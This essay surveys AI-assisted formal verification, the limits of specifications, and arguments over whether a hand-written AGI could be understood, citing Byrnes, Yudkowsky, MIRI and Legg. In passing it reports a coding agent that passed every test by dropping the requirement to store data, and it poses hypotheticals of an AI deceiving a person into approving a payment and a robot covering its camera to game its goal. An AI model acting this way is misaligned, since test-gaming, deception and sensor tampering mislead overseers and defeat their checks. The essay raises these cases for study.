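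By July 2026 an agent could write some very hard proofs without an expert's help. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave Claude Code one theorem at a time from Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at once and share memory. The agent wrote a proof, the checker reported the first error, and the agent tried again, up to thirty times. It proved all 4,257 theorems in the library's core. Earlier systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems they were tested on, which were mostly easier. People had already stated and proved the Iris theorems, so the experiment tested only whether the agent could write proofs. The agent also proved 72 theorems that people had not yet translated into Lean, another proof language.

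In *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of AI proofs for seL4. They counted about 70,000 statements to prove, or 140,000 including older versions. At $12.60 each, the average cost for one AI system, the proofs would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million. At Klein's rate, the human work on the kernel proof cost up to about $3 million. The AI estimate leaves out the cost of writing the specification and assumes that the AI would succeed every time, but prices are falling quickly. Xu and colleagues' own agent solved a standard set of mathematics problems for $0.17 each. At that price, 70,000 statements would cost about $12,000, though statements about a kernel may be harder to prove.

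Anthropic and the company Theorem applied formal verification to existing software in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found mistakes that people had missed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026) gives the length of the proofs as 180 million lines.

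The libraries' existing fuzz harnesses, small programs that feed random inputs to a library and watch for crashes, served as the specifications, so people did not write new ones. Claude proved that no input could make the harnesses fail. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this result covers only 239 harnesses, inputs under 64 megabytes and a model of one type of computer. *Pre-QED* (2026) notes that each proof covers only the calls its harness makes, so another program that uses the same library differently gets no guarantee. It adds that the proofs, at about 600,000 lines each, need essentially no human review as long as the checker and the computer running it are sound.

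### Proof without understanding

A proof can certify a program that nobody has read, but someone still has to understand the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and how to model the program.

Even simple software can pass its tests or be proved to meet a specification without doing what its users want. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, and the result passed every test. It also describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. That property is essential, but a program that left the data unchanged would have it too, so anyone who wants useful compression has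 to specify or test for it separately.

Errors can also lie in the software a proof depends on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a researcher tested a verified compression program with random inputs and found a memory error in the supporting code that runs Lean programs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a past bug in the checker's soundness, its ability to reject false proofs. The post still presents a Lean proof as important evidence but recommends extra tests when an AI wrote the proof.

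Many programs have no specification. Andrews and Zhang (2026) note in *Formalizing CPython* that Python, one of the world's most popular programming languages, has no precise written definition. In practice, Python is whatever its main implementation, CPython, does. AI agents wrote 613,318 lines of Lean to describe 16% of CPython and prove properties of it, which led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs could crash the program or corrupt memory.

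Some properties of a general AI would be no harder to specify than seL4's. A designer could require that the AI never write outside its assigned memory, that it stop within a second of receiving a shutdown signal, or that it never send a payment without an approval code from a named person. These guarantees would be very useful, but the last one would still hold if the AI had deceived that person into approving the payment. Ruling this out would require a definition of deception, and perhaps a description of what the person believed. A rule against harming anyone would require a model of the world and an exact account of harm, and nobody has written either. The properties people can specify mostly concern how the AI connects to the rest of the world, but much of what they want to know concerns its judgment.

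### Constructability

In *From Deep Learning to Constructability* (April 2024), Épiphanie Gédéon and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie proposed returning to readable AI by having language models, which are not readable themselves, write a new AI in plain code, possibly with some small neural networks in it. Reviewers would examine each proposed change, called a pull request, before it became part of the program. The builders would keep the language models in a secure laboratory and release only the reviewed program.

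Supporters of hand-written AI systems expected people to be able to see a system's goals, remove an unwanted feature without retraining, check the parts with automatic tests and AI reviewers, and look up when and why each change was made. For example, if a program for screening job applicants penalized women, someone could find and delete the code responsible.

Their best precedent was the chess program Stockfish. Before it adopted a neural network in 2020, Stockfish was far better than any human player, and its Elo rating had risen by more than 700 points while its code stayed about the same length. This is evidence that a readable program can become superhuman without becoming unmanageably large, but it may not apply to tasks that lack the exact rules and clear outcomes of chess.

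Gédéon and Segerie's own prototype was much weaker. It recognized one type of flower by combining small networks for parts such as petals. It was right 76% of the time on a test where guessing would give 50%, while an ordinary small network was right 92% of the time. They described their reasoning as speculative and said the plan might not yet be possible.

They also tried to show that a person could keep up with a very large program. Someone who learned one new concept a minute for 20 years would learn about ten million. At ten lines of code per concept, that makes 100 million lines, about the size they give for Apple's macOS. But this estimate assumes the person never sleeps. Just reading 100 million lines at ten seconds each would take 139 working years, and by then other people would have changed much of the code. The plan therefore relies on AI reviewers for most of the reading. One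 reader of the proposal mentioned the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and concluded that guarding fully against such tricks means guarding against all bugs.

AI models can now write large programs, and developers are finding it hard to review what they produce. *PDD Kit* (2026), from the research group GitHub Next, asks what a team is vouching for "if nobody can review every line an agent writes". With Microsoft Research, the group developed an approach in which people review a plan of what the software should do. A proof shows, as far as possible, that the code does what the plan says, and tests cover the rest.

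This is the judgment of people who build such tools, not a measurement. They label their diagram of how reviewers spend their time as illustrative, and settling the matter would take a study of how well developers can predict the behavior of code they have approved. Still, their judgment agrees with that of programmers at Microsoft, who said years earlier, when people wrote the code, that understanding a change was the hardest part of reviewing it. The CPython project took a similar course, with a second AI agent rather than a person deciding which functions to accept.

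The plan could still help people repair mistakes by giving them a history of changes and a program they can edit, as XCON did. But its claim to transparency depended heavily on people reading the code, and developers now seem to be giving up on reading even programs much simpler than an AGI. Proofs could replace some of that reading, though only for properties people can state.

### Size and task compared with XCON and Cyc

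The verified programs are small, but not always vastly smaller than large hand-written AI systems. XCON had 6,200 rules, and since a rule usually takes several lines, it was probably longer than seL4, but not vastly longer. XCON took over 50 person-years to develop, about twice as much work as seL4. The programs in the 123 libraries are smaller than their total suggests. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives about 18,000 machine instructions for a typical program in the study, so the 180 million lines are many separate proofs about fairly small programs. Cyc, with 24.5 million assertions, was far larger than any of them.

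The tasks differ even more than the sizes:

| System | Size | What people could specify |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | Nearly everything the kernel should do |
| Libraries in Anthropic's study | About 18,000 machine instructions per program | No failure when a harness runs |
| XCON | 6,200 rules | Every part has a place, and no slot holds two |
| Cyc | 24.5 million assertions | Each conclusion follows from the assertions |

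A proof could have been quite valuable for XCON. In the cabinet example, a programmer trying to prove that every part has a place would have got stuck on the tape drive without a slot and found the missing rule before any customer did. But engineers supplied other requirements one at a time, such as putting the operating system's disk in the main cabinet. The specification would have had to include those too, and to keep changing along with the half of XCON's rules that DEC changed every year.

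Some modules in Cyc's inference engine could be verified. For example, one module uses a precomputed table to answer whether Austin is in the Milky Way. A proof could establish that the table always gives the same answer as the chain from city to planet to galaxy. This would remove much of the worry about reasoning that a trace doesn't show. But the proof would use Cyc's assertions as its specification, so it couldn't establish that those assertions are true.

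## Whether a hand-written general intelligence could have been understood

Nobody has built a hand-written artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Whether people could have understood one is therefore a matter of argument, and depends largely on how it would have acquired its knowledge of the world.

### Facts that people type in and facts that a program learns

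Steven Byrnes posed the problem as a dilemma in a comment on Cole Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), and expanded on it in his own post that August. An AGI would have to know that tires are usually black, along with a vast number of similar facts. Byrnes asked whether these facts would be in its source code.

To write a general intelligence by hand, people would have to spell out everyday knowledge in detail. For tires, they would have to record that there are many kinds, that some aren't black, and that a black tire stops looking black when it gets muddy. They would then have to do the same for mud. Byrnes thought this was unrealistic, and that if anyone managed it, the code would be so long and complicated that it would be basically inscrutable. Reading Cyc's 24.5 million assertions would take one person 34 working years, and Cyc fell far short of general intelligence.

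If the facts are not in the source code, the code must define an algorithm that learns them, such as the fact that tires are usually black. Such code could be short and clear, but so was the training algorithm for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. The algorithm repeatedly had GPT-3 predict the next piece of a text, calculated how each of its 175 billion weights had contributed to the error, and adjusted them all slightly. Programmers understand every step, but they can't interpret the resulting weights.

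Byrnes doubted that storing the knowledge in another form would help much. A learned causal network with 175 billion unlabeled arrows would contain entries such as "Node 484280985 connects to Node 687664334 with weight 0.034". A network with only 175,000 numbers might be easier to study, but Byrnes noted that an average adult knows 20,000 words. That leaves fewer than nine numbers to store all the knowledge about each word.

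His argument is stronger for learned facts than for typed-in ones. Someone could still read the typed-in entry about muddy tires, correct it, and see in a trace when the program had used it, as Cycorp's staff could with Cyc. Size mainly makes the program harder to predict, because nobody can work out what millions of entries will do together. If the knowledge is learned, people can't read even the individual entries unless the designers find a way to make them readable again.

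### What Yudkowsky wanted instead

Byrnes was trying to make sense of a 2022 tweet in which Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about billions of inscrutable numbers. Yudkowsky made the same complaint that June in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that people have no idea what is going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices and tensors of floating-point numbers". (A matrix is a grid of numbers, and a tensor can have more dimensions.) He worried that no available tool could reveal whether such a system was planning to kill people.

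But Yudkowsky did not want a bigger Cyc. When the economist Robin Hanson pressed him on what was wrong with Lenat's reasons for building Cyc, Yudkowsky replied with a list of his own essays. Hanson took one of their main points to be that having an AI work out particular facts from general principles is far more useful than having people list the facts for it. Yudkowsky would therefore have agreed with Byrnes that people should not type in facts such as the color of tires.

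He hoped instead for methods of learning and deciding that people had designed and could explain. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) described MIRI's search for such methods, which grew out of ideas by Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and Soares. MIRI wanted to replace gradient descent, the method of small adjustments that trained GPT-3, with new foundations for optimization "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go". It also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be "very transparent as cognition, without being GOFAI". GOFAI, or "good old-fashioned AI", is the hand-written kind.

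MIRI kept the technical details secret, but Soares disclosed that the group wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language with strict rules about data types, and used theory to reason about what the code would do. He did not expect the new algorithms to sort pictures of cats soon. He was still optimistic, and wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope to keep it as their main work. Soares didn't know whether the cause was their own execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. They gave up partly because progress was too slow for how soon they thought AGI might arrive, and some staff still had hope for the underlying ideas. The failure is much stronger evidence that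 a small group couldn't do it in about three years than that no one could, and outsiders can't examine the work to find out what went wrong.

### Goals that people can read

Several people who replied to Byrnes thought a designed AI could have a readable goal and a readable way of making decisions even if nobody could read its knowledge of the world. For example, an invented household robot has to decide what to do about laundry on a clothesline. Its designers have typed in a cost of 10 for wet laundry and 2 for the work of bringing it in. The robot's learned weather model gives a 35% chance of rain:

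```
Plan                     Expected cost
Leave the laundry out    35% x 10 = 3.5
Bring the laundry in     2
```

The owner can see why the robot brings the laundry in, even if the 35% estimate for rain came from a neural network that nobody understands. If the estimate had been 15%, the expected loss from leaving the laundry out would have been 1.5, and the robot would have left it there.

Large language models mix their knowledge and their decision procedures together in the same weights, so nobody can remove the decision procedures and read them separately. A designer who starts from scratch could keep the two apart.

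Even then, the goal has to refer to something the robot has learned to recognize. Suppose it judges whether laundry is wet by looking through a camera. The quantity its designers call "wet laundry" may measure only whether the camera *shows* wet laundry. If covering the camera costs 1, that plan beats both of the others. *AGI Ruin* makes the general point that nobody knows of a test of a webcam's picture that only a safe world could pass. As with the renamed sprinkler network, someone still has to find out what a learned quantity stands for, because a readable formula doesn't show it.

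The robot's list of plans would at least include "cover the camera", so its owner could object before it acted. This is an advantage over a system that produces only an action, but it would be smaller with an AGI that considered millions of plans and described them in concepts it had learned for itself.

Yudkowsky did not think people could simply write down good goals for an AI. *What I Think, If Not Why* argues that an English sentence like "make people happy" can't describe the values a safe AI needs, and that testing alone can't guarantee them. By 2022 he thought human values were too complicated even to teach an AI on the first try, let alone to code by hand.

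According to one reply to Byrnes, Yudkowsky's early plan was for a small team to program an AI's goals directly and prove that it would keep them while it rewrote itself. The finished AI might be inscrutable, but people would have a mathematical guarantee about what it was trying to do. It would be verifiable but lack most other kinds of transparency. The commenter considered the plan wildly overoptimistic. Another commenter thought the plan had become more plausible because AI systems could help with the proofs, and agents have since become much better at writing them. But someone still has to state what to prove, and nobody has managed to do that for an AI's goals.

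### Restricting how people build a program

Another reply borrowed a rule of thumb from security engineering. People who want a complex thing to be secure should restrict how they build it, because securing something built in an arbitrary way is much harder. A programmer who writes in a suitable formal language can often prove quite easily that the program is secure, but proving the same about a program downloaded from the internet may be practically impossible.

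The commenter illustrated this with the Collatz problem, which concerns a very short program:

```
Repeat until the number is 1:
    if it is even, halve it
    if it is odd, triple it and add 1
```

Starting from 6, the program produces 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and stops. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and reaches a maximum of 9,232. When the commenter wrote this in 2025, mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades without proving that the program stops for every starting number.

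Computer checks of every starting number up to 2 to the power of 71 don't quite remove the doubt about a real program that uses 64-bit integers, although somebody else concluded that they did because those integers are smaller. Tripling a large 64-bit integer can push it past the limit, so that it wraps around like the sum in Bloch's binary search. The program would then follow a different sequence from the one the computers had checked.

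A programmer who needs a guarantee can avoid such loops and write only loops with a fixed limit, such as 1,000 repetitions. If each repetition finishes, the whole loop must finish, and a reader can see this without knowing what the loop calculates. However, the program may reach the limit before it finds an answer.

Restrictions on a learning program's source code may not be enough, because the trouble could lie in what the program learns. One commenter imagined a learning algorithm that stored each concept in a known format and used it in a known way, so that people could understand any one concept even if there were a billion. Another researcher, who was trying to work out how intelligence operates, suggested controlling an AI by limiting how many steps ahead it could plan. This limit is easier to interpret than one on a neural network's computing power.

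Byrnes objected that nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan needs, and that such a plan may need fewer steps than the intended one. A student who wants a high grade can copy someone's answers, which takes one step, or study, which takes a hundred, so a ten-step limit would rule out only studying. He also thought the format of the knowledge had little to do with the most important distinctions, such as the difference between advising a person and manipulating them.

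His objections are good, but restrictions are still useful. Programmers can use them to guarantee that a program will stop, or that one part of it can't write to another part's memory. The seL4 team planned to isolate a million lines of Linux this way. Nobody has shown how to restrict a learner so that it can acquire useful knowledge about people but can't use that knowledge to manipulate them.

### Why a powerful predictor can't be simple

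The argument so far assumes that a learning algorithm for an AGI could be short. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved a limit on how short some learning algorithms can be. A theoretical method called Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence using all the programs that could have produced it, with more weight on shorter programs. It can be defined in a few lines and can learn any sequence a computer could generate, but no computer can run it. Legg asked whether a method that computers can run could be similarly simple and general.

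In his setup, a *predictor* is a program that reads a sequence of zeros and ones and guesses each next bit, with no limit on its time, memory or data. It *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The *complexity* of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

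Here is a toy predictor. It guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. To defeat it, someone can build a sequence whose next bit is always the opposite of its guess:

```
Bits so far    Guess    Next bit
(none)           0         1
1                1         0
10               0         1
101              1         0
1010             0         1
```

The result is 101010 and so on forever. A child could continue it, but the predictor gets every bit wrong.

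A programmer could add a rule to guess that the bits will keep alternating if there are at least two and they have alternated so far. The new predictor learns 101010 after two mistakes. But the same trick now produces 1001101010, with "10" repeating from then on, and the new predictor gets every bit of it wrong. Another rule could handle this sequence, but the trick would then produce another sequence that the predictor gets wrong.

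The trick works on every predictor that a computer can run. It also takes very little code, since a program for the opposite sequence needs only the predictor and a few instructions to run it, write the opposite bit and repeat. If the predictor is 1,000 bits long and the extra instructions take 100, the opposite sequence has a complexity of at most 1,100. A 1,000-bit predictor therefore can't learn every sequence of complexity 1,100 or less. More generally, where c is the length of the extra instructions:

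```
complexity of opposite sequence  <=  complexity of predictor + c

If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n,
the opposite sequence must be more complex than n, so:

complexity of predictor  >  n - c
```

Guessing at random doesn't avoid the problem. If a predictor gives probabilities, someone can always choose the bit it considers less likely, and the predictor will do no better than a coin toss. Legg also argued that the result extends to AI agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

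A second theorem in the paper limits what can be proved about predictors. Suppose a short program searches through all possible proofs until it finds a proof that some predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to 5,000 bits, and then outputs that predictor. If the search program is about 1,000 bits long, it is a 1,000-bit description of the predictor. But the predictor's complexity has to be close to 5,000 bits, so the search can never succeed. Such predictors exist, but nobody can prove that any particular predictor is one of them. Legg estimated that this limit begins at a complexity of around 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. He concluded that developing very general predictors would eventually have to become mainly experimental.

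### What the theorem leaves open

Legg's theorem is sound, but it does not show that an AGI had to be inscrutable. Some people have read it that way, including one reader of Byrnes's post who thought it explained much of why MIRI's research had failed.

Legg's result concerns the worst case. The opposite sequence is constructed from the predictor's own code to make it fail, and the weather isn't generated that way. A predictor that always guesses 0 can learn any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complicated the beginning is. Legg also proved that one short predictor can learn every sequence that a program can generate within a generous time limit, which allows almost 2^n steps to reach the nth bit. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore practically impossible to compute.

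This short predictor is far too slow to use in practice, though. After reading 100 bits, it would run every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in all. Legg noted that a similar theorem holds if the measure of complexity takes running time into account. A practical predictor may well need a lot of built-in or learned knowledge to compensate for its limited running time, but the theorem doesn't estimate how much it would need in the real world.

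A short program can also become more complex by learning. In the theorem, the only data a predictor gets is the sequence it is predicting. A program that has first read a library is a different and much more complex predictor, even though its source code hasn't changed. Wyeth applied this to language models. Their training algorithm is fairly simple, but people use the trained model, which is highly complicated and can keep learning from what they type.

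Complexity and opacity are different properties. A directory of a million random ten-digit telephone numbers has a complexity of about 33 million bits, yet anyone can use it and predict what it will return. The Collatz program is three lines long, but mathematicians have tried for decades to work out its behavior without success.

Legg's own example of a powerful predictor is also easy to explain. To learn every sequence of complexity up to n, it needs the number of programs of up to n bits that produce endless output. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until that many have produced one bit more than the data so far. It then picks one whose output matches the data and copies its next bit. Programs that halt or disagree with the data eventually drop out.

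Nearly all of this predictor's complexity lies in a single number, which could have about 300 digits when n is 1,000. No general method exists for calculating it. A reader can therefore understand exactly how the predictor works and still be unable to obtain or check the number it needs.

### Short learners that become opaque

Wyeth thought it was possible to write "a fairly short algorithm for intelligence", and that the algorithm would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. Wyeth called this argument intuitive speculation and cited Legg's theorem as one of several pieces of support.

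Another part of the argument comes from data compression. A program compresses a file by exploiting patterns such as repeated phrases. Any obvious pattern left in the result could be used to shrink it further, so a perfectly compressed file looks random to anyone who can't decompress it. Wyeth suggested that understanding is a kind of compression and that deep knowledge might therefore look like noise from outside, even though the right machine could run it.

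Wyeth also cited a theorem by the computer scientist Manuel Blum, who proved that some problems have no fastest program, because any program that solves them can be replaced by a much faster one. A commenter explained that the faster program can replace a long calculation with stored answers. Cyc's precomputed table of locations did something similar, but this hid the steps in between.

Wyeth was not sure that starting with a short algorithm would make an AI safer, since a complicated program that pursued the same goal might be about as safe. Simple code also doesn't necessarily reveal what the goal is. The training objective of a language model is exact and easy to state, but the model may end up pursuing something else. Wyeth still expected a deeper understanding of intelligence to lead to safer algorithms, because people could choose more wisely what to optimize. One reader agreed that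 a well-understood design could prevent particular failures, but added that understanding an AI often just means knowing how it will kill you.

The weak point in this argument is that a useful AI need not be perfectly compressed. Researchers have found recognizable structure inside trained networks, so the weights are not pure noise.

### Matrices and five million lines of Python

Much of that structure appears in 1a3orn's essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), which argues that neural networks may be the most readable route to general intelligence that people have. OpenAI's researchers found neurons that responded to ideas as abstract as Catholicism. Other researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and changed a single activation (a value inside the network as it runs) to redirect a maze-solving program. 1a3orn granted that researchers had not explained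 the vast majority of the weights in large models.

1a3orn argued that general intelligence probably requires a huge number of simple, connected units. Animals became intelligent by adding neurons. AI researchers spent decades on specialized programs for translation and image recognition, and neural networks then overtook those programs within a few years. Of the networks known to be possible, those built from ordinary matrices are the easiest to study. A researcher can copy a digital network, stop it at any point and read every number in it. Brain cells are much harder to follow because they fire at different times, and in a machine with physical artificial neurons, even reading the strength of one connection could be a major task.

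1a3orn argues that networks are hard to understand because of what they learn about. People can write about anything that exists and much that doesn't, so any model that predicted human writing as well as GPT-4 would contain a representation of the whole world. Such a model would be hard to understand even if it didn't use matrices.

How easily people can understand a program depends heavily on its subject. A simple spam filter learns one weight for each word, so its owner can see that "lottery" counts as evidence of spam and "meeting" counts against it. Nobody wrote these weights by hand, but people can read them because the inputs already have names. A program that recognizes mugs in photographs starts with thousands of pixels, and no single pixel is evidence for or against a mug.

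1a3orn's case is plausible, but it depends on comparing matrices with known alternatives. MIRI had been looking for an unknown alternative, and the history of AI can't show that none exists. 1a3orn calls it only "probably false" that substantially more readable alternatives exist.

In an exchange with the researcher who had suggested limiting how far an AI plans, Byrnes asked whether an image classifier with 100 million weights would be easier to understand than one with five million lines of Python and a million meaningless variable names. He thought the Python was obviously less inscrutable, but not by much. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take about seven working years. Byrnes expected similar difficulty with other readable methods. In his review of *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, he noted that today's probabilistic programs typically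 have a handful of parameters that people can interpret, but he expected a version scaled up to AGI to have billions of unlabeled nodes and connections.

The other researcher's best example was arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock. To find the time five hours after nine o'clock, a person adds nine and five and subtracts twelve. A neural network had learned to do these sums with waves, which is roughly like turning the hours into angles. Nine o'clock is 270 degrees and five hours is 150 degrees, so the total is 420 degrees, or one full turn plus 60 degrees, which is two o'clock. Both methods are correct, but a programmer would write the first, and it is much easier to read.

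Byrnes replied that the readable version has no unlabeled parameters, and that no AGI could do a real task that way. People know a simple rule for clocks but not for recognizing a mug, although they can recognize one themselves. The researcher guessed that a readable image classifier might need at most hundreds of lines. Byrnes thought this was certainly wrong, since a person can easily recognize tens of thousands of kinds of objects.

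The researcher also argued that it is easier to prove things about Python than about a neural network, and that other programs can rewrite Python into a clearer form without changing what it does. Byrnes thought such rewriting would make the code only somewhat less inscrutable, because the visual world is complicated. That doesn't fully answer the argument, because five million lines that a machine can search, test and simplify could be much easier to repair than 100 million weights, even if no one could read all the lines. Nobody has built this classifier, so the size of the advantage is a guess.

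### Understanding shared among a team

No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but people don't usually call airliners inscrutable. Perhaps a hand-written AGI would also have counted as understood if a team understood it together.

Dividing the work among many people would be enough for local readability. A hundred people could read all of Cyc's assertions in about four months, at ten seconds per assertion, and each could become an expert on one subject. A group could also divide the work of tracing a conclusion. If the conclusion depended on facts about medicine, law and plumbing, a doctor, a lawyer and a plumber could each check the relevant steps. They would need to agree on what the shared terms meant, and the trace would have to be short enough to divide up in reasonable time.

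Predicting the system's behavior is harder to divide among people, because it depends on how the parts interact. If a hundred people each knew a different hundredth of the assertions, no one person would know both assertions in about 99% of pairs. Good modules would make most of those pairs irrelevant, but someone would still have to notice the ones that mattered. Minsky was describing this situation when he said "there isn't any one programmer."

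An AGI that was better than its makers at some task would also be unpredictable to them, however they built it. The developers of the chess program Stockfish could read every line of its hand-written version and predict that it would make a legal move and probably win. But they couldn't predict its next move in a difficult position, or they could have played as well as it did. *AGI Ruin* makes the same point about AGI, arguing that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plan, the AI is much weaker than they are in that area.

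Yudkowsky compares people who read such a plan to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the correct design of an air conditioner. That person, or even a large team from the same century, could examine every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the design relies on laws of physics that they don't know.

Verifiability requires the least shared understanding. As with seL4, a team could rely on a proof that no member could keep in mind, but only for properties they knew how to specify. They could not rely on one for a plan whose effects depend on facts only the AI has discovered, because nobody on the team could have put those facts into the specification.
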